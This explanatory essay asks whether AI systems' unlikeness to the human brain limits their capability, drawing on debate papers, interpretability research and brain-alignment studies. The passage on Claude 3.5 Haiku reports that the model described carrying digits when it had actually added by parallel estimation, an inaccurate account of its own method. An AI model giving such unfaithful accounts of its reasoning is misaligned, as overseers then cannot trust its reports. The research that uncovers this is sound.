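# Does being unlike the human brain limit what AI can do?

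## What does the argument from unlikeness claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose abilities are about as broad and deep as a person's. People disagree about whether anyone can build such a system, and a few think it already exists. Both sides mostly accept that today's AI systems do not work the way human minds do. Some critics infer from this that the abilities of these systems will stop short of general intelligence. This argument from unlikeness is about capability, meaning what a system can reliably do, whatever method it uses.

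### The exchange in Nature

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a Comment published in Nature in February 2026, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already do. It defines general intelligence as strong performance across mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Erika Johnson, who reported on the Comment for the University of California, describes its three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: basic literacy and conversation, olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The Comment judges that the leading models have cleared the first two tiers, and few humans ever reach the third.

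This standard does not consider resemblance to people. Chen and colleagues treat the human brain as one kind of cognitive architecture among others. In a passage that the philosophy site Daily Nous reproduces in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that we judge whether other people are intelligent by their behaviour, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads. They want to judge machines the same way.

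Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus soon published a short reply in Nature. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They cite a 1964 experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds then sorted pictures they had never seen, which does not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. The reply also describes a comparison of people and language models as judges of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts.

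That comparison helps the critics only up to a point. The researchers could detect the different process because it led to different behaviour in the hard cases. A difference in process that never affected behaviour would not limit what a system can do. The pigeons and the news ratings are good reasons to keep testing behaviour, with wider and harder tests, before crediting a machine with general intelligence.

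### What a language model is, and three ways to be unlike

A neural network is a computer program loosely inspired by brains. It simulates simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. The bottom layer takes in numbers, each layer transforms them and passes them on, and the top layer gives the output. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter, and these weights store whatever the network has learned.

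A large language model is a neural network that engineers first train to predict text. *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes the procedure. The network receives a stretch of text with the next word missing, such as "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. "Deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates how much to change each of the network's weights, and the training program adjusts them to make the real next word more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text to tune all the weights, of which OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion.

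The units of text are tokens, which are often fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The standard network design, the Transformer, has a step called attention that uses earlier text to adjust how the model represents each token, so "baseball" earlier in a sentence can rule out the animal sense of "bat". Developers then train the model further on examples of following instructions and on human ratings of its answers. They also train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before answering.

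All this is plainly unlike a childhood. But "unlike" is vague until one fixes a level of description, and here many writers turn to the neuroscientist David Marr. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, explain his three levels of analysis and apply them to these systems:

- The computational level is the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. For a cash register the problem is addition, which is why the order of the items makes no difference to the total.
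- The algorithmic level is the procedure and the representations the system uses to reach a solution.
- The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries the procedure out. A laptop and a person with a box of index cards can both run the same sorting procedure.

Language models differ from people at the implementation level because they run on chips rather than neurons. It is much less clear how far they differ at the algorithmic level, because researchers cannot simply read the learned procedure off the weights. They also differ in the problem that shaped them, since models are trained to predict the next token and evolution did not select people for that. This last difference has measurable effects. In tests that Ku and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because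 "30" appears more often in written text. So unlikeness can predict particular errors. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and an error in one model is weak evidence about what later models can do.

### General intelligence and ceilings

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the term AGI goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used nearly anywhere that would otherwise need human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose something easier to measure. They would score an AI system on each of ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They look at what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. They think some parts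 of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for machines.

Definitions like these share a core: ability of sufficient breadth and depth across many kinds of cognitive task, with humans as the model case. This is a workable though imperfect sense of general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) disputes that a single capacity underlies it, and predicts that AI will combine superhuman skill with errors few people would make. If that is right, a machine could be far ahead of us in some respects and behind in others for a long time, and there would be no clear answer to whether it had reached general intelligence.

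A more radical objection is that humans are not general either. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that evolution made us good at the tasks our survival depended on and that we cannot see our own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player ever, yet it is not especially hard to write a program that plays much better. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already argued that this reasoning confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that actual brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

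Both sides may be right, since one describes an idealised brain and the other a real one. The objection still matters because, if the brain is specialised for certain tasks, being unlike it is not an obvious handicap at others. It remains an open question whether AI will match people across the range of things people do.

People who argue from unlikeness are asserting a ceiling, a level of ability that a kind of system cannot pass however much anyone scales it up or improves it. A system can fall short today without having a ceiling, and the claim depends heavily on how broadly the kind is defined. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote, in a line Mitchell quotes, that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training. That ceiling covers language-only systems, not AI in general, and LeCun himself now proposes, with Goldfeder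 and colleagues, that the field aim for machines that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do. Many of the most powerful language models now also work with images, audio and video, so it is not clear that even the narrower claim applies to them.

### The missing premise

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. Humans are the model case of general intelligence.
2. Human intelligence comes from a particular mechanism, that is, from certain parts, representations and steps.
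3. AI systems work by a different mechanism.
4. Therefore the abilities of AI systems will stop short of general intelligence.

The conclusion does not follow. The same reasoning would prove that aeroplanes cannot fly because they do not flap their wings as birds do. To be valid, the argument needs a further premise, that general intelligence requires some feature that brains have and that AI systems lack and cannot acquire.

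To argue from unlikeness that AI is limited, a critic has to name a feature of the brain and show that any generally intelligent system would need it. Showing only that humans rely on it is an easy mistake. The critic also has to show that AI systems don't already have it in some form and that no later design could. A list of differences between brains and computers, however long, only supplies candidates for the feature. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating the difference itself as proof.

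Better versions of the argument name a specific feature that intelligence requires. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, suggests that any generally intelligent system, "biological or otherwise", must be able to carry knowledge across domains, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. None of these requirements is specific to humans. Chen and colleagues answer that intelligence does not require autonomy, because an oracle that spoke only when asked a question, and was always accurate, would still be intelligent. They also argue that intelligence does not require a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner objects that the point of requiring a body is that intelligence depends on feedback from an environment, which Hawking had. But a robot or a software agent might get such feedback too.

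The lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, tries to supply the premise systematically. Bakshi keeps a candidate property only if any general intelligence would need it, it does not reduce to another entry on the list, it belongs to its own level of description, and at least two research traditions support it. This cuts thirty candidates to twenty-three, including symbol grounding, the link between a system's internal symbols and the things they stand for. Bakshi concludes that scaling up current systems cannot by itself produce AGI. But, as Bakshi concedes, humans are the only available example of general intelligence. Three of the four disciplines Bakshi draws on (anthropology, law and economics) study people, so any agreement among them rests on that one example.

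### Proof, evidence or a warning about tests

Some writers hold that AI's unlikeness to the human brain proves there is a limit to what it can do. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go furthest, arguing that AGI is impossible because human intelligence comes from a complex system that nobody can adequately model. Their argument depends on that extra premise, not on difference alone. LeCun and Browning also argue for a limit, but only for language-only systems. Mitchell gives the reason: "human development and learning are entirely unlike the training process of LLMs". People seek out information, intervene in the world, have bodies and care about consequences. This simplest form of the argument leaves open which of the differences matters and why.

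The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also at Daily Nous, defends the more modest idea that unlikeness is evidence. If we know that a human brain produced an answer without help from a phone, that is relevant information, and using it is not bias. Similarly, he says, a quick look is enough to tell that the fruit in a grocery is real, until you learn that many people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin is writing about whether a machine is intelligent, but the reasoning also applies to what it can do. We know from long experience with humans that a person who passes the bar exam can very probably do many things the exam did not cover. That experience is a poor guide to a system unlike the human brain.

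Being unlike the brain removes one reason to credit a machine with untested abilities, but it doesn't give us a reason to think the machine lacks them, let alone that it always will. That conclusion requires a record of failures that occur where the mechanisms differ and that persist as systems improve. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think this record exists, and call the models' limitations "central rather than peripheral". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

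Such evidence quickly goes out of date. In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues could still play down AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as fast recombination of known techniques. By July 2026, an AI system had solved a long-standing Erdős problem, the unit distance problem, by combining two areas of mathematics in a way nobody had really tried.

Mitchell discussed that result in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), and called it creative. In that interview she takes the mildest position, that tests built around humans can mislead us about machines because machines are unlike us. She describes AI as an alien kind of intelligence that works, learns and reasons very differently from people. Her example is Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar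 Pfungst found that the horse had been reading faces, since it failed when it could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. In a modern parallel, an AI system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers, and went on answering them when researchers withheld the diagrams.

Cases like these separate performance, what a system does on a given test, from competence, its capacity to meet the standard of the task under good conditions. A student who has memorised one solution can perform well without competence, while a competent student may freeze in the exam. Mitchell wants tests of machines to include controls and fresh variations that would distinguish the two. Unlikeness can therefore make a test overstate or understate a system's competence, but neither error implies a limit on what AI can do. Mitchell does not assert such a limit in the interview.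 When her host asked whether AI systems still cannot transfer their skills to new domains, as she had said five years before, she answered that she did not know how to talk about transfer in a system "trained on everything". She leans further towards a limit in her Yale Review essay, where she writes that the inconsistency of these systems "arguably results from the intrinsic limitations of LLMs".

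### Capability, understanding and consciousness

Part of the disagreement is about inner processes rather than capability. Maudlin's main example is an enormous look-up table that lists a suitable response to every possible typed input. By stipulation, the table would pass any conversational test, but Maudlin says that nobody would call it intelligent. That may be true, but the table lacks the right kind of inner process, not the ability to do what the test demands. Salvaggio (2026) likewise criticises the Comment for its theory of mind, and grants in the title, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, that models can do things without thought.

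In *AI and the human mind*, another letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes. Engineers built the models, and in Vannacci's view statistical prediction of tokens is enough to explain what they do, so there is no need to infer understanding. Establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. But people would fail this test if neuroscience one day explained human behaviour completely, and explaining an ability does not diminish it. The argument also overstates how well the models are understood. Keller and Eisenmann point out that researchers cannot predict many of the models' abilities from the training objective, the data and the architecture.

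*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a different limit. It compares most AI systems to aeroplanes, which fly by different means than birds and so cannot explain how birds fly. On this view, being unlike the brain limits what AI can teach us about human thought but need not limit what AI can do. "Understanding" is harder to pin down, because people use the word to mean successful performance, the right internal processes or an internal model of the world. Mitchell mentions a philosopher who had counted twenty-five types of understanding.

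Consciousness, or having experiences, is a separate matter. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, puts behaviour on one level and information processing on the next, then splits Marr's implementation level into three: causal structure, the functions of an organism, and its coupling to an environment. Someone could believe that consciousness depends on those deeper levels and still agree with Chen and colleagues about everything a machine can do. Goldfeder and colleagues describe such a view, on which an AI might meet every performance standard for AGI and still only simulate intelligence because it lacks subjective experience. This view matters for forecasts of what AI can do only if one also assumes that some abilities require experience.

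## How unlike the human brain are AI systems on the inside?

Artificial neural networks began as a simplified description of the nervous system. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that networks of them could calculate. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces today's AI back to that model. Engineers have since redesigned the networks many times, mostly to get better results and seldom to copy biology. Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, concludes that the two are alike only in that both learn by adjusting the strength of connections. The table sets out the main differences.

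| | Human brain | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Units | About 86 billion neurons, whose voltage and firing rate change continuously and depend on recent inputs | Simple units that add up weighted inputs and apply a fixed function, with no memory of earlier inputs |
| Wiring | About 7,000 connections per neuron, or some 600 trillion in all, many of them in loops | Layers that pass numbers forward; by Stone's comparison, about 2 trillion connections in GPT-4 |
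| Learning rule | Changes in connection strength, by rules that neuroscientists only partly understand | Back-propagation from errors in the output |
| Training data | Years of sight, sound, touch and action, with something like 100 million words by the late teens | Trillions of tokens of text, often with images and audio, then practice on tasks with feedback |
| Memory after training | Experience keeps changing the connections | The weights normally stay fixed; the model works from the text in front of it and any notes or files it can open |
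| Energy use | About 20 watts | Hundreds of watts or more for each chip, and many thousands of chips for training |
| Body | Senses, muscles, and a need for food and sleep | None by default, though some systems control robots, vehicles or computers |

Some of the differences in these rows come from how companies currently run the systems. Stone points out that a brain stays active after a conversation ends, while ChatGPT stops. But a developer can put a model in a loop that keeps calling it, and companies now run models as agents that work for hours without a new message from a person. The learning rule is a deeper difference. Stone reports that researchers generally consider it implausible that brains learn by back-propagation.

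The table also leaves out the procedure that a trained network follows, which is Marr's algorithmic level. It covers the implementation and the training, so the procedure needs separate evidence. Nobody programs the procedure in, so researchers have to find it by analyzing the inside of a trained network. They have done this most thoroughly for small networks that add numbers.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

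Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Clock time works like this with p = 12. Seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock, because 9 + 7 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 4.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

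The network learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, 9 becomes 270 degrees and 7 becomes 210. The sum is 480 degrees. Taking away a full turn of 360 leaves 120 degrees, which is four o'clock.

The network does not store an angle as a single number. It stores the matching point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of the angle. To get from the points for two numbers to the point for their sum, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

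cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 7, the cosine is about −0.866 and the sine is −0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. The point (−0.5, 0.866) lies at 120 degrees, so the answer is 4 again.

Finally, the network scores each possible answer by cos(x + y − z), where z is that answer's angle, and picks the one with the highest score. In the clock example, 4 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score cos 30° ≈ 0.866, and 10, on the opposite side, scores −1.

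With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the answers next to it 0.998. The network prevents these near-ties by using several circles, which step through the numbers at different rates. The angle for a number a is 2πka/113, and the main network relied on k values of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is about 3 degrees from the right one and scores almost as well. On the circle with k = 35, it is 172 degrees away and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

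There is good evidence that the network works this way. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed the other 95% of frequencies, its performance improved slightly. A formula containing only the five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

The network at first memorised the training pairs and did badly on all the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that the angle method had developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, and that the sudden improvement came when further training removed those answers. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* uses this as an example of a network whose test results lag behind its competence.

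### Two networks, two methods

Networks do not always find the same procedure, even for a task this simple. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two very similar one-layer networks on addition modulo 59. The network with ordinary attention learned the method above, which they call Clock, while the one with attention held constant learned a different method, which they call Pizza.

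Both networks start by placing the numbers on a circle. Pizza then takes the midpoint between the two numbers being added. On the 12-hour clock, 9 and 7 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 240 degrees. The numbers 1 and 3 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 60 degrees. Both midpoints are on the same straight line through the centre, as are those of all other pairs that add up to 4. Every other total has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is nearest, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

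This method has a weakness that Clock lacks. Numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, have their midpoint at the centre, which is on every line, so it doesn't identify the sum. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but the closer a pair is to opposite, the lower the network's score for the right answer. The network compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues let it use only one, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

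The researchers used this weakness to tell the methods apart. In the network with constant attention, the strength of the right answer depended on how far apart the two inputs were. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's outputs, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Networks often ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel, and some learned stranger solutions that used no circle.

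How different the methods are depends on how closely one looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a set of remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Each circle in the network narrows down the answer, much as a remainder does, and together the circles determine it. A brain and a network could likewise follow the same general method using different steps.

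### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Circles also appear in full-sized language models. In *a geometric calculator*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI, describes a part of a language model that represents each number on several circles. For each circle, that part computes the sum modulo the circle's period, so a circle with a period of 10 would give only the last digit of the answer. Goodfire says this probably looks alien, but notes that mathematicians commonly break things down in the same way.

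Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied addition in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model out of more interpretable parts, called features, and traced which features influenced which. They then checked the results by suppressing or activating the same features in the real model.

To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at the same time. One path estimates the sum. Features that respond to numbers around 36 and around 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds only the last digit, with a 6 and a 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the model's answer.

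At school, people learn to add the ones, carry, and then add the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku does not carry, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that, like many people, it has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. It also estimates, as people often do. It is unusual in doing both at once and combining the results.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the computation behind the 95 in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They think the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. Training shaped the adding directly, but the explanation imitates explanations that people wrote. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence about whether the method resembles ours. The mismatch between the method and the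 explanation doesn't affect whether the sum is right.

The model also uses its feature for adding 6 and 9 outside explicit arithmetic problems. The feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute an observation would end, and in academic citations. For an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995 by combining the volume number with features for the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So the model has learned something more general than a list of sums, and it can use it without being told to add.

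Other steps in the same model look like ones a person might take. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, the model activated features for possible last words of a line, such as "rabbit", before it started writing that line.

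These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody has a full account of the procedures any large model uses. The claim that AI systems reason in a completely alien way therefore has about as little direct support as the claim that they reason as we do.

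### Predicting brain activity from networks

Researchers cannot yet read the brain's procedures either, so they usually compare networks and brains indirectly. They show the same pictures or play the same stories to both, then use part of the data to fit a simple formula that converts the network's internal activity into the brain's recorded responses. Finally, they test how well the formula predicts the brain's responses to the remaining material and adjust the score for noise in the recordings.

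By this measure, some AI systems do resemble the brain. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes how this work took off about a year after AlexNet, the network that started the current boom in AI. Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons do in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. A network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained to predict the neurons' activity. The resemblance came from training the network on a task that brains also have to solve.

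Language models show a comparable match to the brain. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes how researchers can map a model's internal activity directly onto activity in the language network, the set of brain regions dedicated to language. The match is partial because language models also learn things that have little to do with human language ability, such as when to start a new line.

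A high score means that a simple formula can predict the brain's activity from the network's. It doesn't mean that the network and the brain go through the same steps. Clock and Pizza networks, for example, both place numbers on a circle, so comparing only their first stage would miss the difference between them.

### Do capable networks become alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on one shared statistical model of the world, whatever the networks' design and training data. These representations are lists of numbers, one for each input, and inputs that a network treats as similar get similar lists. If the hypothesis is right and extends to brains, AI systems will become more like us as they improve, and the argument that AI is limited by being unlike the brain will gradually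 lose its premise.

The main measure in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) is how many neighbours two networks share. For each picture in a set, it compares the pictures that each network places closest to it and calculates the overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also overlapped more with one another. The paper also compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

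Huh and colleagues offer several explanations for why representations converge. Each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a network that performs many tasks. A larger network can also form a wider range of representations and is more likely to reach the best one. Brains deal with the same world and many of the same tasks, so the reasoning should apply to them too. But Huh and colleagues accept that different senses pick up different information, which may limit the convergence. Touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour.

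Later tests support a weaker version of this claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that standard similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks use longer lists of numbers, which raises the similarity expected by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so having more layers also raises the score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only similarity above that level.

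Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between capability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As language models become more capable, they increasingly place the same things next to each other as vision models do, but not at the same distances. The researchers call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

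The dispute has continued. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of measure differ in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes four studies that applied different criteria to the same models and reached conflicting conclusions.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Their representations were similar, but their reasoning was not. Networks were more alike before training (a similarity score of 0.864) than after it (0.612). The paper concludes that much of the likeness among language models comes from their shared design. The biases that Gröger and colleagues describe may account for part of the high score before training. The paper compares the models with mammals,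 whose early visual areas are alike across species while the areas for planning and decisions differ greatly.

None of these tests involves a brain, so they can't show whether better systems are more like brains. Vision models learn from photographs people took and language models from text people wrote, so the models might resemble each other simply because they learn from the same human record.

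### Better vision, less likeness

For several years, vision networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted brain activity better, but the trend then broke down. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, and on how well they predicted recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys. Each monkey focused on many different points in each of 14 images, which let the researchers map the parts of an image that made the neurons respond.

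Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to be worse at predicting how the monkey neurons responded. One network with 74.3% accuracy predicted the responses as well as another with 84.9%. In the most accurate networks, the units that best matched the neurons often responded strongly to the background, whereas the neurons responded to faces, objects and the things that usually surround faces. Fourteen images per monkey is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen brain areas that respond to faces. But they found the same decline in three sets of recordings on Brain-Score, a public site that ranks networks by how well they predict brain data.

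According to a 2025 paper by Linsley and colleagues, networks' match to the monkeys' neurons on Brain-Score improved until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. At that accuracy, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. In a separate comparison of several hundred networks, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, released in 2023, matched the monkeys' neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

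The same paper compares the strategies networks and people use to recognise objects. In an online game called ClickMe, participants highlighted the parts of a picture that would help a virtual student recognise the object in it. Different people highlighted much the same parts. The researchers calculated which parts of each picture had most influence on each network's answer. The network that matched people best captured about half of the variation in what people highlighted. More accurate networks matched people much less closely, because they had begun to rely on things like background textures and even labels and watermarks.

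The networks did not have to become less human as they improved. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to recognise objects while also giving weight to the parts of the picture that people had highlighted, using maps for 200,000 images. These networks predicted the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the others and avoided the trade-off between accuracy and likeness to the brain. The six included ordinary designs that the researchers had not altered to resemble a brain. So most of the difference from the brain came from the training and the data, which are easier to change than the hardware.

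Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues found a decline. Their larger study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 vision models with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, made with electrodes, brain scanners and sensors on or near the scalp. The match improved with more training data and computing, then levelled off in every set. Extra data helped more than extra parameters. With little training, a network modelled on the visual system matched the recordings best, but with more training, standard Transformers caught up and could overtake it.

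Linsley and colleagues ranked existing networks by accuracy and tracked the ones that matched the brain best at each level of accuracy. Their study shows what happened to networks that engineers tuned for accuracy by every available means. Gokce and colleagues trained most of their networks under controlled conditions and varied the amount of data, computing and parameters. This approach is better at isolating the effect of scale, and it suggests that scale alone does not make networks less brain-like. In both studies, accuracy kept rising after likeness to the brain had stopped rising.

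Gokce and colleagues also found that training networks partly on brain recordings raised the match further, with no clear sign of levelling off as they added recordings. The plateau is therefore a limit of ordinary training, and networks trained to match the brain can get closer to it.

### Language models and the brain

Studies of language models have found something similar, though in smaller models than the leading ones. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters predicted brain scans of nine people listening to stories. In one family, the models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters did equally well, and both did better than the one with 1.5 billion. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) likewise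 found no consistent gain between about 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, in a study of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, examines the Platonic hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true and brains share the same representation, larger models should match brain data better. The review describes one study in which the match rose steadily with size, and another in which the gain from size shrank or reversed once the researchers controlled for the larger models' longer lists of numbers. Gröger and colleagues identified the same problem in comparisons between networks.

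A different kind of test shows larger models becoming less like people. It uses surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is, which equals the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the word in its context. In bits, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. People take longer to read words with higher surprisal, so a model whose probabilities match people's expectations should predict their reading times.

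Larger language models are worse at predicting human reading times, and *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) found the same for brain activity. The study tested 17 models from three older families on two sets of brain scans, one from 78 people listening to stories and the other from people reading short passages. In both sets, predictions got worse as the models got larger. The decline was less regular than for reading times, which Lin and Schuler attribute to noise in brain scans.

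The likely reason is that larger models are better at predicting words. Earlier research on reading times found that they learn to predict rare words that still surprise people, so their surprisal is too low to match a human reader's. On this measure, then, large models' divergence from people is a by-product of greater skill rather than a sign of weakness.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), however, provides the most direct support here for the idea that likeness to the brain matters for ability, at least for language. It describes an experiment that trained language models to lose their match with brain recordings while keeping their general ability to predict text. These models did worse on tests of linguistic skill than comparison models that kept the match. In many cases, models tuned to match the brain better did better on the tests than the original models.

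But when Oota and colleagues compressed language models by storing their weights less precisely, the models got worse at grammar and at following connections between sentences, yet most of them predicted brain activity as well as before. The features that match brain activity may therefore be useful for language without being enough for it.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) cites work by AlKhamissi and colleagues that followed models through training. The models' match with the brain rose first, then their command of grammar, and only later their functional competence, the ability to use language for things like reasoning. The abilities closest to general intelligence thus appear well after the match has begun to rise. The brain recordings also contain very little about people solving problems, since almost all of them come from people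 who were looking at pictures, listening to stories or reading short passages. They show how far networks resemble the parts of the brain that handle vision and language.

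## Can one ability be produced by different mechanisms?

The argument from unlikeness only works if general intelligence depends on a mechanism that brains have and AI systems lack. The two networks that learned to add in different ways, Clock and Pizza, show that different mechanisms can produce at least one small ability. Philosophers have debated the general case since the 1960s under the name multiple realizability. The encyclopedia entry *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) gives memory as an example. People remember with the help of the hippocampus, bees remember with the help of very different structures called mushroom bodies, and someone might one day have a silicon memory implant.

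### The octopus argument

In the 1950s, some philosophers held that sensations are brain processes in the same way that water is H2O. If pain is like this, every creature in pain must have the same type of brain state, and only creatures in pain can have it.

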